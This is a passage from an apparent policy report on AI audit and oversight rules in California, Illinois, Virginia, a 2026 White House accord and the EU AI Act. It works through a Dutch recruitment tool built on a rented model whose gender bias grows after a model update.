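The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits, but its less demanding successor, SB 53, requires none. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

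California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on frameworks and incidents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates sought mandatory audits in both laws, but neither law as passed includes them. Readers of a framework published under SB 53 can learn what a developer has promised, but they have no independent auditor's report on whether the developer kept those promises.

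In 2026 California adopted two laws on AI auditors, which Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, which would audit AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, testified at hearings on both bills. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the bills' sponsors amended them in June to work together.

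These laws could fill a gap in the Illinois law, which tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" although there are few settled methods for auditing AI. Illinois will create demand for audits in 2028, and California may by then have standards and a list of auditors. But the list's value will depend on its entry requirements, and the standards will be hard to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Miranda Bogen, who directs the centre's AI Governance Lab, told CIO Dive that California's framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

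Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to investigate the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, which the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027. DLA Piper lists the study law as SB 384.

| Law | Who must act | Does it reach the system people use? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use hiring tools | Yes, through records of past decisions |
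| Illinois, SB 315 | The largest AI developers | Only as far as the developer's own framework does |
| California, SB 53 | AI developers, with more duties for large ones | No, it covers published documents and incident reports |
| California, SB 813 | A state agency | No, it sets standards for auditors |
| California, AB 1405 | The state and AI auditors | No, it regulates who can offer audits |
| Virginia, HB 797 | A state commission | No, it orders a study |

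These laws would give an insurer little direct help in finding out what its rented model does today. California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data, which would not show this either.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models, did not sign.

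The Accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Unlike the Illinois law, the four layers do not require the auditor's findings to be published.

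In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

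The companies have no deadline for completing an audit. They also agreed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what the company will count as adequate.

It is also unclear how closely the auditors will examine the models. The Accord asks them to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the auditor will "monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls largely by reviewing records and testing alarms, but monitoring model safety suggests continuing checks on the models themselves. The Accord covers deployed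 models, so an audit could include the system customers use, but each company can negotiate how extensive its audit is.

Desai, whose company could gain from stricter rules, objects that the Accord does not define who can act as an assessor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Existing arrangements support this criticism, since METR's continuing access at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI could both plausibly count as partnering with an independent evaluator.

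No regulator can penalise a company that misses the dates. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not say who might serve on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories accept in the Accord that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

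### Federal audits and the threat to state laws

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire independent verification organisations, licensed and overseen by the federal government, to audit them, DLA Piper reports. Licensing would address Desai's complaint about unqualified assessors more directly than the Accord does. How far the audits reached into the served models would depend on the final text, which could differ greatly from the draft.

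The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. Its legislative proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, would do this without creating new regulatory bodies, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. Congress has not enacted the proposal. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the White House had already issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but such an order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

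In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring considers federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term. It argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, since developers that sell across the country must comply with all three. MultiState reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and calls this route to national rules "reverse federalism".

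Illinois also lets a developer comply with its law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal measure must require independent audits at least as strict in substance as the state's own, so the voluntary Accord probably would not qualify. This provision would not protect the Illinois audits if Congress overrode state law, which it could do before the first audit is due to begin in January 2028.

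## The EU AI Act and the regulator's power to examine a model

American audit laws rely on private auditors, who in Illinois will mostly check whether a developer follows its own written rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets a public authority demand a provider's documents and test its model. The Act also requires data governance, so it shows what data governance and outside examination add to each other.

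The Act regulates AI systems according to their use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. It has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. National authorities supervise most systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose models.

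### A recruitment tool on a rented model

Suppose a Dutch software firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool sends each CV and the firm's instructions through an API to a large American model. The firm has not trained a model of its own. Euronews (2025) lists CV analysis among the high-risk uses, so the firm will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A company can decide that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a company in the EU must write down its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask for the reasoning. New York's employers, by contrast, can exempt themselves without telling anyone. The Dutch firm could hardly use the EU exemption, because the Act always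 treats profiling individuals in fields such as hiring as high-risk.

However, the Dutch firm would assess its own compliance, and no outside auditor would have to approve the tool. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve an outside assessment body.

### Data governance without the training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data that companies use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. A company must consider where its data came from, why it was originally collected, how it was labelled and cleaned, what is missing, and whether biases in it could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the setting where the system will be used, so CVs from Californian engineers would be a poor test of a tool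 that ranks Dutch nurses.

The firm cannot answer these questions about the rented model's training data. Article 10 covers only the testing data for systems developed without techniques that involve training a model, and the firm could reasonably say that its tool is such a system. Nobody would then have to show that the data behind the model's rankings is suitable for recruitment. A regulator could reply that the tool depends on a trained model, but then the firm would have to vouch for data it has never seen.

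Article 10 should at least give the firm a good set of test cases. Suppose the firm tests the tool on CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with comparable qualifications. At launch, the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 280 of the women, an impact ratio of 0.93.

To test for ethnic bias, the firm would need data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. A new Article 4a allows companies to use such data to detect bias if no other data would work, provided they secure it and delete it afterwards. It also bars other parties from accessing the data. On its face, this safeguard would stop the firm from giving the ethnicity labels to an outside auditor, which could make it harder to check independently how the tool treats applicants.

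### What the model's provider must disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation of each model's training, testing and evaluation results, which the AI Office can request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations. Trade secrets can limit what those companies receive. The AI Office can obtain trade secrets but must keep them confidential.

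Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the training content. The Commission's template, issued in July 2025, requires more than California's AB 2013 does. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. They give the amount of data only in broad ranges. The Dutch firm might learn that a jobs website was a major source, but not how the model responds to a career break in a woman's CV.

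Article 25 may be more useful to the firm. As amended, it requires the firm and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule. Facchini found no public contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes, so the rule could strengthen a small firm's negotiating position. But Article 25 does not mention notice of changes, and the two sides may disagree about what help the firm needs.

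Article 25 also covers companies that turn someone else's general AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must provide documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited customers from using its system this way, which it could probably do with one sentence in its terms.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to test these models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Providers must also reduce serious risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 55 does not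 require anyone outside the company to do the testing.

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the AI Act. Signing does not create a legal presumption that the provider has complied.

Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

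These exceptions could matter a lot, because the company makes the initial judgement on both and qualified evaluators are scarce. Clear criteria for evaluators would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody suitable exists. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

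Under the Code, signatories should also give independent evaluators free access to models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories should not retaliate against evaluators who follow agreed rules when testing models and publishing the results. This protection resembles the safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall propose, but it covers evaluators the company has selected rather than anyone who tests in good faith.

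The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

The Dutch firm would gain little directly from these evaluations. The Code requires every signatory to consider the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not discrimination in hiring. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include harm to fundamental rights that spreads through products built on a model. Bias in a model behind hundreds of recruitment tools might therefore count as a systemic risk, but the provider would first have to identify it as one.

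### What happens when the model changes

Six months after the tool's launch, the provider points the model's alias to a new snapshot. The firm runs its 2,000 test CVs again, and the tool now shortlists 300 men and 210 women, so the impact ratio has fallen to 0.70. The gap of nine percentage points is more than four times its standard error of about two points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

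The firm found this only because it repeated the test. The Act will require companies to keep monitoring high-risk systems after launch, and that monitoring matters here at least as much as the quality of the original data. Article 53 requires the model's provider to update its documentation, but it sets no deadline and does not require a warning to customers.

If the firm thinks the provider's documentation is inadequate, it can complain to the AI Office through a special channel for companies that build on models (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The European Commission's *Article 91* then allows the Commission to demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could ask which snapshots European customers used and when the provider switched them. A provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

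Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider's answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article doesn't mention weights, but its wording is probably broad enough to include them.

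Under Article 92, the Commission would choose the evaluators, and the provider could not refuse them access without risking a fine, whereas METR depends on the provider's goodwill. But the Commission must explain the purpose of its request, so the provider would know about the evaluation and could prepare for it. Article 92 also does not require proof that the model under examination is the one customers use, which Abraham and Bucknall could not verify for any provider. The evaluators could partly check this by sending the same questions from ordinary customer accounts.

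Even a thorough evaluation might not settle the firm's complaint. The AI Office would check whether the provider had met its duties for the model, which do not include ranking Dutch men and women equally. A national authority would have to judge the recruitment tool itself. If the authority could not finish without information about the model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

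If the American provider had built the recruitment tool as well as the model, the AI Office would supervise both. The July amendments give the Office much stronger powers over systems built this way. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. They can also order access to the system and appoint outside auditors, and a company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. No embedded assessor has comparable rights. However, most of the staff and computers the officials would want to examine may be in the United States.

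The same powers cover AI built into very large online platforms such as X. The AI Office could therefore investigate Grok on X, although a badly written system prompt would break few of the Act's rules for ordinary chatbots.

| Part of the Act | Who learns something | What they would learn in this example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | The firm and national authorities | Whether the test CVs are suitable, and what bias they reveal | December 2027 |
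| Article 25 | The firm | Whatever its agreement with the supplier provides | December 2027 |
| Article 53, documentation | The AI Office and, in less detail, the firm | The model's abilities, limitations and test results | August 2025 |
| Article 53, public summary | Everyone | The main sources of the training data | August 2025 |
| Article 55 | The AI Office | Serious incidents and, on request, the provider's tests for large-scale risks | August 2025 |
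| Article 91 | The Commission | Internal records, possibly including when the model changed | August 2026 |
| Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | How the model they examine behaves | August 2026 |

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and restrict access to the market.

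Article 10 was also due to apply from August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the July amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems. For systems used in employment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties start in August 2028. The Commission can already examine the American model, but the Dutch firm doesn't yet have to meet the Act's data governance rules.

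The firm may not have to meet the high-risk rules in December 2027 either. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy, so a company that sold one copy in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged tool for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

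It is unclear whether a new version of the rented model would count as a change to the tool's design. If it would, the American provider could bring the Dutch firm under all the high-risk rules by updating the model. If not, the tool could run on a completely different model and remain exempt.

The Act defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system as a change that the company did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Abraham and Bucknall's objection to undefined terms such as "substantial" change is therefore partly unfair. The drop in women's rankings might well qualify, but the firm would have to notice it first. The exemption for older systems refers instead to "significant changes", and the amendments don't explain how to decide which changes are significant.

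### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler also says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

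According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU's requests to AI developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary.

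Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's own incidents of unauthorised access. In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about external evaluation as well as security and monitoring.

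Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the Act covers some internal uses, such as processes essential to providing a service to others. If the Act does not cover prototypes under test, the Commission cannot use Article 92 to examine the models that caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

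Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). All reported uses of the EU's powers over models so far have been requests for information, so it has not yet publicly tested its power to evaluate a model.

### Staff, secrets and small firms

The AI Office may lack the people to use its powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff, about one for each provider that received a request in August. The July amendments require the AI Office to have adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's budget process. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can hire outside experts, but it will compete with AI companies and their auditors for the same few specialists.

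National authorities, which will supervise the Dutch firm's tool, may be even less prepared. The deadline for telling the Commission about their single contact points for AI supervision was August 2025, but Gao reports that only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026.

Providers worry that regulators or their experts could leak trade secrets. The Act addresses this with confidentiality duties, and it lets providers withhold secrets from customers but not from the Commission. This seems a reasonable compromise. For example, the Commission could demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report if it needed that evidence to assess Anthropic's compliance with the Act. The public might learn nothing more, but someone outside the company could check whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions.

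Smaller firms object to the cost. The July amendments let them use simpler technical documentation and quality management, and cap their fines at a lower level. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases. These changes reduce paperwork, but the Dutch firm will still have to test its tool each time the rented model changes.

The AI Office could reduce that cost by examining a model once on behalf of all the firms that build on it. But Article 92 does not require the AI Office to tell those firms what it finds.
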